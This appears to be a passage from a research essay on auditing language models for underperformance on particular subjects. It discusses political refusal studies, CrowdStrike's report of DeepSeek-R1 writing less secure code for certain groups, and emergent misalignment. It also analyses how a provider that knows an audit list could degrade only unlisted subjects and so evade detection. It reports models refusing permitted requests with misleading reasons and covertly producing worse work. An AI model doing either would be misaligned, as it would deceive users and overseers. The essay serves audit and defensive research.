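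Better templates solve part of this. An auditor could take names from a register of software libraries and ask the model to fix a fault in a program that uses each one. The same approach can test whether a name affects answers on an unrelated subject, as CrowdStrike did when it added political phrases to coding tasks. But someone still has to think of the task without help from the list. Names therefore work best within the branches of a subject classification that contain many of them, such as politics, geography, medicines and software.

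### Lists of countries

Countries are a rare case where an auditor can get a nearly complete list. The United Nations has 193 member states, and including disputed territories brings the total to around 200. Two studies published in 2026 used countries as entries, but both tested far fewer than 200.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) covers ten jurisdictions. The board rules on Meta's decisions about posts and is funded by Meta through an independent trust. It chose five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and compared them with five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each, it picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government in general. It put every target into seven templates and sent each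 request five times to each of ten models from six companies. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a response.

Two templates asked for criticism of the target, in a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive jurisdictions and 14% for the permissive ones. Three other templates asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and the models refused 41% of those requests for both groups. The last two concerned violence, and the models refused more than 90% of those for both groups. An auditor who used only the opinion templates on the same countries would have found no difference in refusals between the groups.

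Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of the requests for criticism in permissive jurisdictions and 59% in restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused none in permissive jurisdictions and 30% in restrictive ones, and Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group. Some of the figures for individual models are unreliable. For example, the report's text gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of zero, but a table gives it a rate of 25% for Taiwan.

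Most of these refusals were open and so were not covert underperformance, but some came with misleading reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Xi Jinping or "any other political leader", yet it wrote all five that the board requested against Donald Trump. The board also counted a flyer as a refusal if it praised its target or stayed neutral, which a user might not recognise as a refusal. The board could not determine the cause of the differences, which could be the training data or deliberate restrictions.

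The board chose its five restrictive jurisdictions partly because they are prominent in debates about online speech, so the 34% cannot serve as an estimate for every country with similar laws. Freedom House rates all five as "not free" and the other five as "free", so the study has no data on "partly free" countries. With only five jurisdictions in each group, the size of the effect is also very uncertain. In the board's statistical model, the odds of refusal are 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 27.

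Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, although it protects free speech. For Taiwan, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests for criticism, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. An auditor who used the list of UN members as a complete list of countries would have missed this, because Taiwan is not a member.

Drawing ten countries at random would have been a poor alternative. If a provider degraded responses for five of 200 countries, the draw would include at least one of them only 23% of the time. But the list is short enough for an auditor to test every country. Covering all 200, with four targets each, the two templates for criticism and five repetitions, would take 8,000 requests per model, fewer than the board sent in total.

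The second study, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested more countries and varied the language. It examined whether government control of the media affects AI models through their training data. The researchers asked four models the same questions in English and in a country's own language, and had a language model judge which answer was more favourable to the country. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) gives an example from their related work on China. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered in English that it is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition.

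For their comparison across countries, Waight and colleagues began with 160 languages found in a large collection of web text. They kept a country if its official national language was one of these, at least 70% of the language's speakers lived there, and commercial models could write the language well enough. This left 37 countries. Of the audit's 6,051 prompts, 4,941 concerned these countries, about 134 for each. The other 1,110 were presumably for a check in which the researchers asked about China and the US in the same languages.

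For countries with less press freedom, the models tended to give more favourable answers in the national language than in English. The pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, and it did not appear in the questions about China and the US. It is only a correlation, and the main results come from early 2025 and include models as old as GPT-3.5. Waight and colleagues posted a repeat of the audit with newer models on their project website.

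They believe the influence has so far been unintentional. Answers can therefore differ by country and language without any decision by the provider, so a slanted answer about Turkmenistan is weak evidence of tampering unless rival models, trained on much the same web pages, give a less slanted one.

The 70% rule makes sense for a study of national media because it links each language to one government. But a general audit that used it to choose countries would exclude every country whose main language is English, Spanish, Arabic or French, and so most of Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Only Japan, Thailand and Turkey are in both this study and the Oversight Board's. Together, the two samples cover 44 countries and territories, and the only one in Africa is South Africa.

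## Underperformance in subjects the list leaves out

An auditor who combines a classification, a log and several lists of names will still miss some subjects. The combined list may omit a subject because no source records it, because it is newer than the list, or because the auditor excluded it on purpose. The auditor may also list two subjects separately but never test them in combination. The reason for a gap affects whether the auditor can know about it and whether a provider can predict it.

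### Subjects that no source records

Classifications, published logs and lists of names can all omit work that a few companies do in private, so adding more sources may help less than expected. Three lists that each miss 20% of subjects would together miss only 0.8% if their omissions were unrelated, but still 20% if they all missed the same obscure subjects.

Even if a tip later leads the auditor to an unlisted subject, methods that worked on the listed ones may fail there. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) set up two small language models to manipulate users in ten ways, such as promoting products covertly or writing unsafe code, whenever a prompt touched a chosen topic. They trained classifiers to recognise the manipulation, then tested them after moving it to a different topic. For several of the ten types, the classifiers' F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1 and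 reflects both missed cases and false alarms) fell below 0.15. The test was easy, because the manipulation was overt and fitted into a single answer. Human experts might cope better with a change of topic, but an auditor shouldn't assume that detection power measured on listed subjects also holds for unlisted ones.

### Subjects newer than the list

A list starts to go out of date as soon as the auditor finishes it. Suppose a list covers every request at first, and each month 1% (an invented figure) of the requests it covers are replaced by requests about new subjects. After a year, about 11% of requests fall outside the list. If an audit with perfect detection then made 300 draws from the list and found no underperformance, it could show only that at most about 12% of requests were degraded, compared with 1% when the list was new.

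Auditors can at least see this gap coming. They can date the list and state that the audit does not cover later subjects.

New questions do not necessarily cover new subjects. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, continuously collects problems from competitive programming sites. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) explains that its makers wanted to avoid problems that models had already seen in training. The new problems serve that purpose, but they are still competitive programming problems. Similarly, an auditor who writes new questions each year for the same list of topics makes the questions harder to recognise but covers no more of the target population.

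### Subjects the auditor excludes

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency designates 16 sectors as critical infrastructure. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) tested whether naming a sector in a prompt changes how secure the resulting code is, and chose eight sectors that rely heavily on software. This was sensible for a project by two people working in their own time, but it leaves out half of the designated sectors. Good results on the eight would not rule out poor results in the others.

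Deliberate exclusions are the easiest gaps to report, because the auditor can name each one and give the reason. Leaving out subjects because they are expensive to test is often harmless, since a provider has no particular reason to interfere with those subjects.

Exclusions for law or safety are more worrying because they tend to cover subjects where providers already intervene. An auditor might refuse to ask about dangerous pathogens, for example. Claude Fable 5 openly sent flagged biology questions to a weaker model. An auditor who avoided biology altogether could not check whether such a restriction affected only dangerous questions or also weakened answers about brewing beer. It is better to exclude only the dangerous questions and keep the rest of the field on the list. Providers can also predict these exclusions, since laws are public and auditors often publish their safety rules.

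### Combinations of listed subjects

A list can include two subjects and still miss a problem that appears only when one request involves both. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, describes a possible case. The company tested whether politically sensitive phrases affected the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote. It ran the openly released model directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

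The company wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. It put the phrases in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The basic instruction was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". The researchers then added a context (such as "for a cybersecurity company"), a political or geographical phrase (such as "based in Taiwan"), or both. None of the additions was relevant to the coding tasks.

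They tested 121 configurations, including the one with no added phrases. Combining these with the 50 tasks made 6,050 prompts. They sent each prompt five times, for 30,250 requests per model. A language model then scored the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the scoring model, a person scored 85 randomly chosen answers, and the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

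CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers when the prompts had no added phrases, and in 27.2% when the system prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43% (8.2 percentage points), which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. The company also reports that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or the religious movement Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied.

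An auditor with a list of coding tasks would have measured the 19% and concluded that the model was capable. An auditor with a list of political topics would have asked about Tibet but not requested code. The answers might have been evasive, like those Arbabi and Kerschbaum received on Chinese politics. Using both lists would have helped only if the auditor combined entries from the two in one request. "Industrial control software for Tibet" meets the definition of a subject because a model can treat it differently from either of its parts.

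### How far to trust the DeepSeek result

Each configuration had 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers and all the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about 1 to 16 percentage points. CrowdStrike published a rate for no other configuration with added phrases. If the company picked this one out of 120 because it was striking, the true rise is probably smaller. Without the rates for "industrial control system" alone and "based in Tibet" alone, readers cannot tell whether combining the two phrases adds anything.

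Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, show that raw differences can mislead when researchers compare many labels. They had seven models write 30.73 million Python programs for 542 tasks while playing people of different genders, countries and occupations, and measured how closely each program resembled a reference solution. In 12 of 14 comparisons, each covering one model and one set of tasks, the results varied most between countries. But there were fewer programs per country, which made the averages noisier. The researchers then shuffled the results within each task 1,000 times and found that the typical variation between countries was no larger than chance alone would produce.

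Using the same method, Eren and colleagues found that occupations made a small but real difference to how the models wrote code, with no consistent effect on whether it worked. They did not measure security, so their results do not contradict CrowdStrike's. CrowdStrike could run the same check on its 30,250 answers.

No independent team appears to have replicated the DeepSeek result. The one direct attempt that is public comes from gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, who worked with Aditya Singh in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They tried four approaches with two of the most prominent phrases and a control:

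- They followed CrowdStrike's method with 20 tasks and five answers to each.
- They asked the judge simpler yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code was open to one particular attack.
- They tested whether the phrases made the model worse at coding in general.
- They ran 282 prompts from an existing security benchmark and checked the code with static analysis, which scans a program for known flaws without running it.

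They found no noticeable difference in any of these. But 100 answers per phrase are too few to rule one out. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a comparison of that size would give a statistically significant result only about 28% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 410 answers with the phrase and 410 without. gersonkroiz also warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that neither replicator had a background in security.

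Their judge rated 85% of the control answers as vulnerable, so adding a phrase could not raise the rate much. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran found flaws in only 1.8% of the code they got from DeepSeek-R1. The figures 19%, 85% and 1.8% all describe the same model, but they come from different tasks and scoring methods. An auditor should therefore use one method to compare answers with and without a phrase, rather than judge a model by its absolute rate.

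The 1.8% is probably too low, because Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran relied on static analysis, which missed some vulnerabilities. When they read 90 programs from categories in which it had flagged nothing, 24 were vulnerable. They tested seven models, one of which returned no answers, and results for none of their eight sectors differed reliably from those for neutral prompts. They used no political phrases, so this was not a replication. Gupta and colleagues also found no systematic link between security and the user's nationality, gender or experience in more than 35,000 programs from two other models.

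CrowdStrike had reported similar findings two months earlier, and OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) lists news coverage of them. According to The Decoder, the earlier tests found flawed code in 23% of standard answers and over 42% of answers for the Islamic State. DeepSeek had not responded when Tom's Hardware covered those tests in *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. The result is plausible but unconfirmed, and CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code is risky.

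### Harm that nobody planned

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content taught it to associate certain groups with something negative, and that this association affected its code. This would be an instance of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. The Decoder mentions the simpler possibility that the training data contains less good code from places such as Tibet.

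*Conditional misalignment* (2026) makes the first explanation more credible. The researchers trained models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. In standard tests, the models answered general questions acceptably, even when much of the mixture was insecure code. When a system prompt about coding came before the same questions, the models gave harmful answers, and those trained on more insecure code did so more often. This is the reverse of CrowdStrike's case, because a coding context affected answers on other matters. Still, the experiments show that training can unintentionally create a fault that appears only in a particular context.

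### Why pairs outgrow any list

A list of N entries contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The table shows how many answers an auditor would need to test every pair five times, the number of times CrowdStrike ran each prompt.

| List | Entries | Pairs | Answers at five per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented frame with six entries | 6 | 15 | 75 |
| A frame of 1,000 topics | 1,000 | 499,500 | About 2.5 million |
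| O*NET's task statements | 18,838 | About 177 million | About 887 million |

Combinations of three are even less manageable, since a list of 1,000 topics contains about 166 million of them. CrowdStrike did not test every combination even with its short lists of phrases. It had 25 options for the context and nine for the political phrase, counting "none" in each, and it tested 121 of the 225 possible configurations.

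Drawing pairs at random does not solve the problem. If only one of the 499,500 pairs is degraded, 300 draws have a 0.06% chance of including it. The chances are better if one topic degrades performance whatever it is paired with, because it then affects 999 pairs. About 1,500 draws give a 95% chance of including at least one of these, though the auditor would still have to recognise the degradation.

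CrowdStrike's design suggests an approach that needs fewer answers. If a phrase makes code worse in general, the auditor can test it on a mixture of tasks and pool the results instead of judging each pair of phrase and task separately. Testing 200 political phrases this way, with 410 answers for each phrase and 410 more for a control, takes about 82,400 answers. At the usual 5% significance level, about ten harmless phrases would look harmful by chance, so the auditor would have to retest every phrase that stood out.

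Pooling fails when the problem is confined to one phrase and one task. Suppose a phrase made the code vulnerable every time on one of 50 tasks and had no effect on the others. If the baseline rate were 19% on every task, the pooled rate would rise only to 20.6%, which an auditor would almost certainly attribute to chance.

An auditor who can sample a provider's live traffic doesn't have to construct pairs, because real requests contain the combinations users need. But very few of those requests will concern control software for Tibet, so a sample weighted by traffic will rarely include one. A regulator who wants to know whether a provider treats any group worse would have to choose the sensitive phrases deliberately and test them across ordinary tasks.

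### When the provider knows the list

Gaps in a subject list do more damage when the provider knows where they are. Suppose a list misses 20% of subjects and the provider weakens its answers on 5% of all subjects. If the provider ignores the list when choosing which subjects to weaken, about 5% of the listed subjects are weakened too. Even if testing a weakened subject reveals the problem only 30% of the time, an auditor who makes 300 draws with equal chances has about a 99% chance of detecting it at least once. If the provider knows the list and weakens only unlisted subjects, the auditor has no chance of detecting it, regardless of the number of draws.

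The undercoverage bound holds in both cases, but the assumption that unlisted subjects resemble listed ones fails when a provider knows the list and deliberately underperforms in subjects outside it.

An accidental problem is also more likely than a deliberate one to show signs in subjects on the list, because a provider working around a known list would have every reason to avoid leaving any there. If DeepSeek-R1's training did make its code worse for certain groups, the same training may explain its refusals and its evasive political answers, which an auditor could notice and follow up.

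A public list gives users some protection, because a provider that underperforms on any listed subject risks being caught. But a provider that underperforms only on subjects outside the list doesn't have to guess which subjects the auditor will draw.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues prove a similar result for fairness audits in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (ICML 2025). They consider classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to remove a post. The auditor checks whether two groups of people receive "yes" equally often, but a dishonest platform can give the auditor different answers from those it gives its users. As a defence, the auditor uses prior knowledge of which models an honest platform could plausibly be running, and becomes suspicious if the answers fit none of them.

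This defence always fails if the platform knows that set. To prove this, the researchers assume that the set contains at least one fair model, since otherwise the auditor could declare the platform unfair without testing it. A platform that knows the set can find a fair model in it and give the answers that model would give, so it appears both fair and honest.

The auditor does better with a private collection of examples whose correct answers are known, because the platform then has to alter its answers enough to look fair without knowing which changes will contradict those examples. In the experiments, platforms could still hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the task was to tell whether someone in a photograph was smiling, the difference a platform could hide shrank towards zero as the auditor used more examples, up to 5,000. When the task was to recognise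 high cheekbones or predict employment, platforms could still hide some of the difference. Honest models make more mistakes on harder tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more wrong answers before suspecting manipulation.

The proof applies equally to topic audits. A provider that answers well on every listed subject looks exactly like an honest one, because an honest one would give the same answers. Private examples are less useful here because they expose a platform that answers the auditor's questions falsely, but a provider exploiting gaps can answer all of them truthfully. A topic auditor therefore gains most from keeping the list of subjects confidential.

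### What a confidential list can do

A provider that guesses which subjects are unlisted will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it weakens performance in 50 subjects that it believes are unlisted, but five of them are on the auditor's list of 1,000. If the auditor draws 300 subjects without replacement and detects every weakened subject it tests, it has an 83% chance of catching at least one of the five.

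It is hard to keep the list confidential when it comes from public sources. Anyone can download O*NET, and a provider that knows an auditor used it can reconstruct much of the list. Lists written by language models are harder to reproduce because different models write noticeably different lists. Providers can also influence a list through what they publish, as Anthropic could have done with a launch post that named three restricted areas and left out a fourth.

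Anyone can calculate that most combinations go untested, so an auditor can conceal only which ones the test includes.

Testing can also reveal part of the list. The provider receives every question, so if it can identify the auditor's account, it learns the subjects drawn so far. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify platforms before an audit, which makes the account easier to identify. They add that a platform can change its model after the audit. An auditor who reuses the same list a year later therefore has less protection than the first time.

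If an auditor keeps the list secret, critics cannot check whether it covers what the auditor claims, and a careless auditor could use confidentiality as an excuse to hide a poor list. One compromise is to publish the method and the estimated undercoverage, but show the entries only to a regulator or a second auditor who has no ties to the provider.

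## Underperformance inside broad entries

Even if the list has no gaps, a provider can hide a weakened subject inside a broad entry that the auditor draws, tests and passes, as happened with pretraining pipelines inside "Machine learning" in the small invented frame. How likely the auditor is to miss the weakness depends on how many other subjects the entry covers and how the auditor spreads the questions within it.

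### How an average hides a degraded subject

Suppose a share s of an entry's questions concern a degraded subject, and the degradation lowers accuracy on those questions by Δ percentage points. Accuracy on the other questions stays the same, so the entry's score falls by only sΔ.

A hypothetical frame covers 10,000 subjects in 100 entries of 100 each, and an honest model would answer 80% of questions correctly on every subject. The provider degrades one subject, and accuracy on it falls to 40%. If the auditor spreads questions evenly over the entry, the degraded subject's share of the questions (s) is 1% and the drop in accuracy on it (Δ) is 40 points, so the entry's score falls by 0.4 points, from 80% to 79.6%.

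Confirming a fall that small takes about 62,000 questions on that one entry, for a test that wrongly flags a sound entry 5% of the time and catches the degraded one 80% of the time. This assumes the auditor knows the honest score is exactly 80%. An auditor who has to estimate that score from an equally good rival model needs about 125,000 questions for each model. Halving the fall roughly quadruples both question counts.

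Differences between ordinary models show the same effect. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted benchmark questions into narrow groups and compared models within each group. On DROP, a reading benchmark, the overall scores of GPT-5.2 and its successor GPT-5.4 differed by 0.7 points, but GPT-5.4 scored 41.2 points lower on questions that required computing with large numbers. That is about the size of the fall in the invented example, and comparing only the overall scores would have missed it. The exact figure may be unreliable, because it is the largest of many gaps and the group may have been tiny (7 questions out of 17 would give 41.2%).

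### Three ways to spend 600 questions

An auditor with 600 questions could draw 30 of the broad entries and ask 20 questions per entry, each about a subject chosen at random from that entry. The auditor could instead draw 30 single subjects and ask 20 questions about each, or draw 600 single subjects and ask one question about each. All three designs put an average of 0.06 questions on the degraded subject, but they differ in what the auditor can learn from the answers.

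| Design | Chance of asking about the degraded subject | Chance of recognising the degradation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 broad entries, 20 questions each | 5.5% | Almost none |
| 30 single subjects, 20 questions each | 0.3% | 0.26% |
| 600 single subjects, one question each | 6% | Almost none |

With broad entries, the auditor has a 30% chance of drawing the one that contains the degraded subject. If the auditor then asks 20 random questions from that entry, there is an 18% chance that at least one concerns the degraded subject, which makes the overall chance 5.5%. Even then, usually only one of the 20 questions will concern that subject. The model gets four out of 20 wrong on an entry with no degraded subject, so the auditor can't distinguish one more wrong answer from ordinary error.

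Asking one question about each of 600 subjects gives the auditor the best chance of reaching the degraded one, and the model will probably get that question wrong. But it will also get about 120 of the other questions wrong, and the auditor can't tell which wrong answer comes from the degraded subject.

Only the auditor who asks 20 questions about a single subject can recognise the problem. Flagging any subject with 10 or fewer correct answers catches the degraded subject 87% of the time when it is tested, and wrongly flags a sound one 0.3% of the time. But the auditor draws only 30 of the 10,000 subjects, so the sample will almost never include the degraded one.

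All of these designs are poor at finding a single degraded subject. To have a 50% chance of catching it with 20 questions per subject, the auditor would have to test about 5,700 subjects, or roughly 115,000 questions in total.

The example also shows that the earlier advice to ask a few questions about many entries works only when a single answer can reveal the degradation, for instance because an expert can see that the model is evading the question. When the only sign is a lower rate of correct answers, asking one question per subject gives almost no power to detect it.

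### What "every topic was covered" means

An auditor who tests all 100 broad entries with 20 questions each can report, correctly in one sense, that every topic was covered. But there is still an 82% chance that none of the 2,000 questions concerned the degraded subject. Under the same flagging rule, the auditor can rule out degradation that affects most of an entry.

| Share of the entry's subjects degraded | Entry's accuracy | Chance that the auditor flags the entry |
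|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.6% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 70% | 5% |
| 50% | 60% | 24% |
| 100% | 40% | 87% |

At 1%, the chance of a flag is practically the same as for a sound entry. An auditor who measured a detection power of 87% on fully degraded practice entries therefore cannot use that figure in the detection formula for an entry in which the provider has degraded only one subject, because the resulting bound would be wrong.

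If the auditor asks one question about each of the 10,000 subjects, "every topic was covered" means that the model answered one question on each. The degraded subject is certain to be included, but there will also be about 2,000 wrong answers, and the auditor could use that total only to detect a problem that affected a good part of the frame.

"Full coverage" means roughly what a reader would expect if the auditor asks 20 questions on every subject, or 200,000 in total, because the auditor would then have an 87% chance of flagging the degraded subject, whichever one it was. A claim of full coverage is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports how many entries there were, how many questions each one got, and how much of an entry a provider could have degraded with little risk of being flagged.

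### What software testers found about dividing up tests

Software testers argued for years over a similar problem. A program may accept millions of inputs, and only a few make it fail. Testers can choose inputs at random, or divide them into groups and test some from each, which is called partition testing. Early simulations found that partition testing was only slightly better than random testing, though most people had expected a large advantage.

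*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) gives conditions under which partition testing is more likely than random testing to find at least one failure. Random testing follows the detection formula given earlier, with perfect detection and with θ, the share of all inputs that cause a failure, in place of q. If group i has failure rate θᵢ and receives nᵢ tests, the probability that partition testing finds no failures is the product of (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ over all groups. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) restates Weyuker and Jeng's result that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all groups are the same size and get the same number of tests. The two methods are equal if the failures are spread evenly over the groups.

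Partition testing benefits when failures are concentrated within groups. If a provider degrades all 100 subjects in one entry, an auditor who asks one question about each of the 100 entries is certain to ask about a degraded subject. If the auditor instead draws 100 questions at random from the whole frame, the chance is only 63%, because some entries get several questions and others get none.

For a single degraded subject, the gain almost disappears. Asking six questions about each of the 100 entries has a 5.85% chance of reaching it, compared with 5.82% for 600 fully random questions. Dividing the frame further never lowers the chance, as Weyuker and Jeng also showed, and the limit is one question for each of 600 equal groups, which raises it to 6%. Asking 20 questions about each of 30 broad entries does slightly worse than random testing, at 5.5%, because it leaves 70 entries untested.

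Entries are rarely the same size, and asking the same number of questions about each can work less well than choosing questions at random. Suppose one entry covers 9,000 subjects and another 1,000, and the auditor asks ten questions about each. If the degraded subject is in the larger entry, the auditor is little more than half as likely to reach it as with 20 random questions. Chen and colleagues describe a proof that allotting tests in proportion to the size of each group is the only rule that never does worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. Here that means 18 questions for the larger entry and two for the smaller. Chen and colleagues don't claim the rule is the best one, and a tester with some idea of where the failures are can do better. In trials on programs with planted errors, the fully divided version of the rule beat random testing by an average of about 7.5%.

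Hamlet and Taylor (1990) were more sceptical in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. In their simplest model, dividing the inputs into groups helps noticeably only when the number of groups is about as large as 1/θ, and even then random testing is at least 63% as effective. In the topic example, that would mean testing each of the 10,000 subjects once. Doing so would be certain to reach the degraded subject, while 10,000 random questions would have a 63% chance of reaching it. They concluded from their simulations that partition testing helps mainly when the tester draws narrow groups around places where failures are likely.

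Later work was more favorable to partition testing. Gutjahr (1999) found that it compares better when the model includes the tester's uncertainty about failure rates, and *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) disputes some of the earlier conclusions about its inefficiency. I doubt the disagreement matters much for a topic audit, because both sides were comparing chances of reaching a failure.

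An AI auditor who tests a subject on which the model's performance is degraded may see only a wrong answer of the kind that honest models also give. This can make underperformance harder to recognize than a software failure, which a tester can usually see because the output differs from the specification.

Hamlet and Taylor also distinguished finding one failure from vouching for every group, and called the second a case of "divide and founder". If an auditor can recognise every degraded answer, 300 random questions with no degraded answers support the claim that less than 1% of the frame is degraded. Making the same claim about each of 100 entries separately takes 300 questions per entry, or 30,000 in total. Being 95% confident that all 100 claims hold at once takes about 76,000 questions.

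### Hidden groups in medical images

Medical researchers found a version of this problem that is closer to AI auditing, because their models also scored well on average. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses "hidden stratification" for data that contains unlabelled groups on which a model may do much worse than it does overall.

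Their best-known case concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.87 overall. A radiologist who looked through its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on images with a drain and 0.77 on images without one. About 80% of the positive test images showed a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who had already been treated and were in less danger than the untreated ones.

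A hip-fracture model gives an almost exact instance of sΔ. It detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the cases. Had it done as well on those as on the rest, its overall figure would have been only about half a point higher. (There were just 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0% is itself a rough estimate.)

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups, and each has a counterpart in a topic audit:

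- An expert can label finer groups in advance, which corresponds to writing a finer frame. This fails for any group that the expert doesn't think of.
- An expert can read the model's mistakes and look for a pattern, which is how the chest drains came to light. Rare groups are easy to miss this way.
- A clustering algorithm can group the images by the model's internal representation of them, so that people need only inspect the clusters with many errors. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of one high-error cluster and 84% of a low-error one. On a set of bone and joint X-rays the clusters did not separate the groups usefully.

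Researchers are still working on how to find underperforming groups within a broad entry. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) covers cases where the records that would define the groups are missing, and points out that important failures don't always follow the categories developers already have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains one way clustering can fail. Developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine took the image, so images that differ only in this way may end up close together even if the model does badly on some of them. A topic auditor who clusters answers by meaning could have the same problem, because a subtly worse answer about chip design is still close in meaning to a good one.

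Even a group with many errors can be too broad. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which looks for groups of errors in image models, argues for small groups whose members fail for the same reason, because a large group may contain several distinct failures. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applies hidden stratification to language models and criticizes leaderboards for rarely publishing scores for separate groups.

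The underperformance in the medical cases was accidental, and in most of them a specialist could find a pattern by reading the errors. A provider that caused underperformance on purpose could choose a subject with no such pattern.

### What a finer list costs

A finer list has the advantage of needing fewer questions. The table shows how many the auditor needs to test the whole invented frame at three levels of granularity, with at least an 80% chance of flagging the entry that contains the degraded subject and at most a 5% chance of flagging any sound entry.

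| Entries | Fall in the affected entry's score | Questions per entry | Questions in total | False alarms expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 points | About 62,000 | 6.2 million | 5 |
| 1,000 | 4 points | About 650 | 650,000 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 40 points | 10 | 100,000 | 330 |

The number of questions per entry falls faster than the number of entries rises, so the total number of questions shrinks, but false alarms increase. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the general calculation. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 100 tests have over a 99% chance.

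A stricter rule helps somewhat, but most flags would still be false alarms. If the auditor asks 20 questions on each of the 10,000 subjects and flags any with 10 or fewer correct answers, they should expect 26 false alarms and at most one correct flag. Flags would also be unreliable in the smaller audit of 30 single subjects, where a flag would be right only about 3% of the time.

Statisticians often handle this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to limit the share of flags that are false. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to groups of people in a fairness audit, and the same steps apply to topics. For each of m entries, the auditor calculates a p-value (the chance that a sound entry would score at least that badly), then sorts the entries from smallest p-value to largest. The auditor finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no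 more than k/m times the tolerated share of false flags, and flags the first k entries. With 10,000 subjects, one of them degraded, and a tolerated share of 5%, that subject would need a p-value of no more than 0.000005, which means six or fewer correct answers out of 20, and it would score that badly only 25% of the time.

Retesting is more efficient here. If the auditor keeps the looser rule and asks 20 new questions about each of the roughly 27 flagged subjects, false alarms fall from 26 to an average of 0.07, and the chance of catching the degraded subject in both rounds is 76%. The second round takes about 540 questions.

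The choice of correction for multiple comparisons can change the findings substantially. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) compared acceptance rates for 146 research topics with the overall rate. Without correction, 59 topics differed significantly from the overall rate at the 5% level. The Benjamini–Hochberg method left 49, a version of it that allows for any dependence between topics left 31, and Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false alarm, left 19. An auditor should choose a method before seeing the answers.

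Skipping the correction can be worse than losing a few findings. In experiments on discovering how models behave, *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) reports that, on average, between 51% and 67% of the discoveries made by three methods were false, compared with 1% when false alarms were controlled. Controlling false alarms also produced more verified discoveries on average, though fewer in one of the three tasks.

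Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested a further safeguard on Claude Haiku 4.5. Before examining the model's errors, they fixed a list of properties that might explain them, such as whether a question required several lookups. They then looked for patterns in one part of the questions and reported only those that reappeared in the rest. The method found a large difference they had built into one set of 160 questions, where the model erred on 65% of the long lookups and 7.5% of the others. It confirmed no patterns on two public benchmarks, which had 150 and 115 questions.

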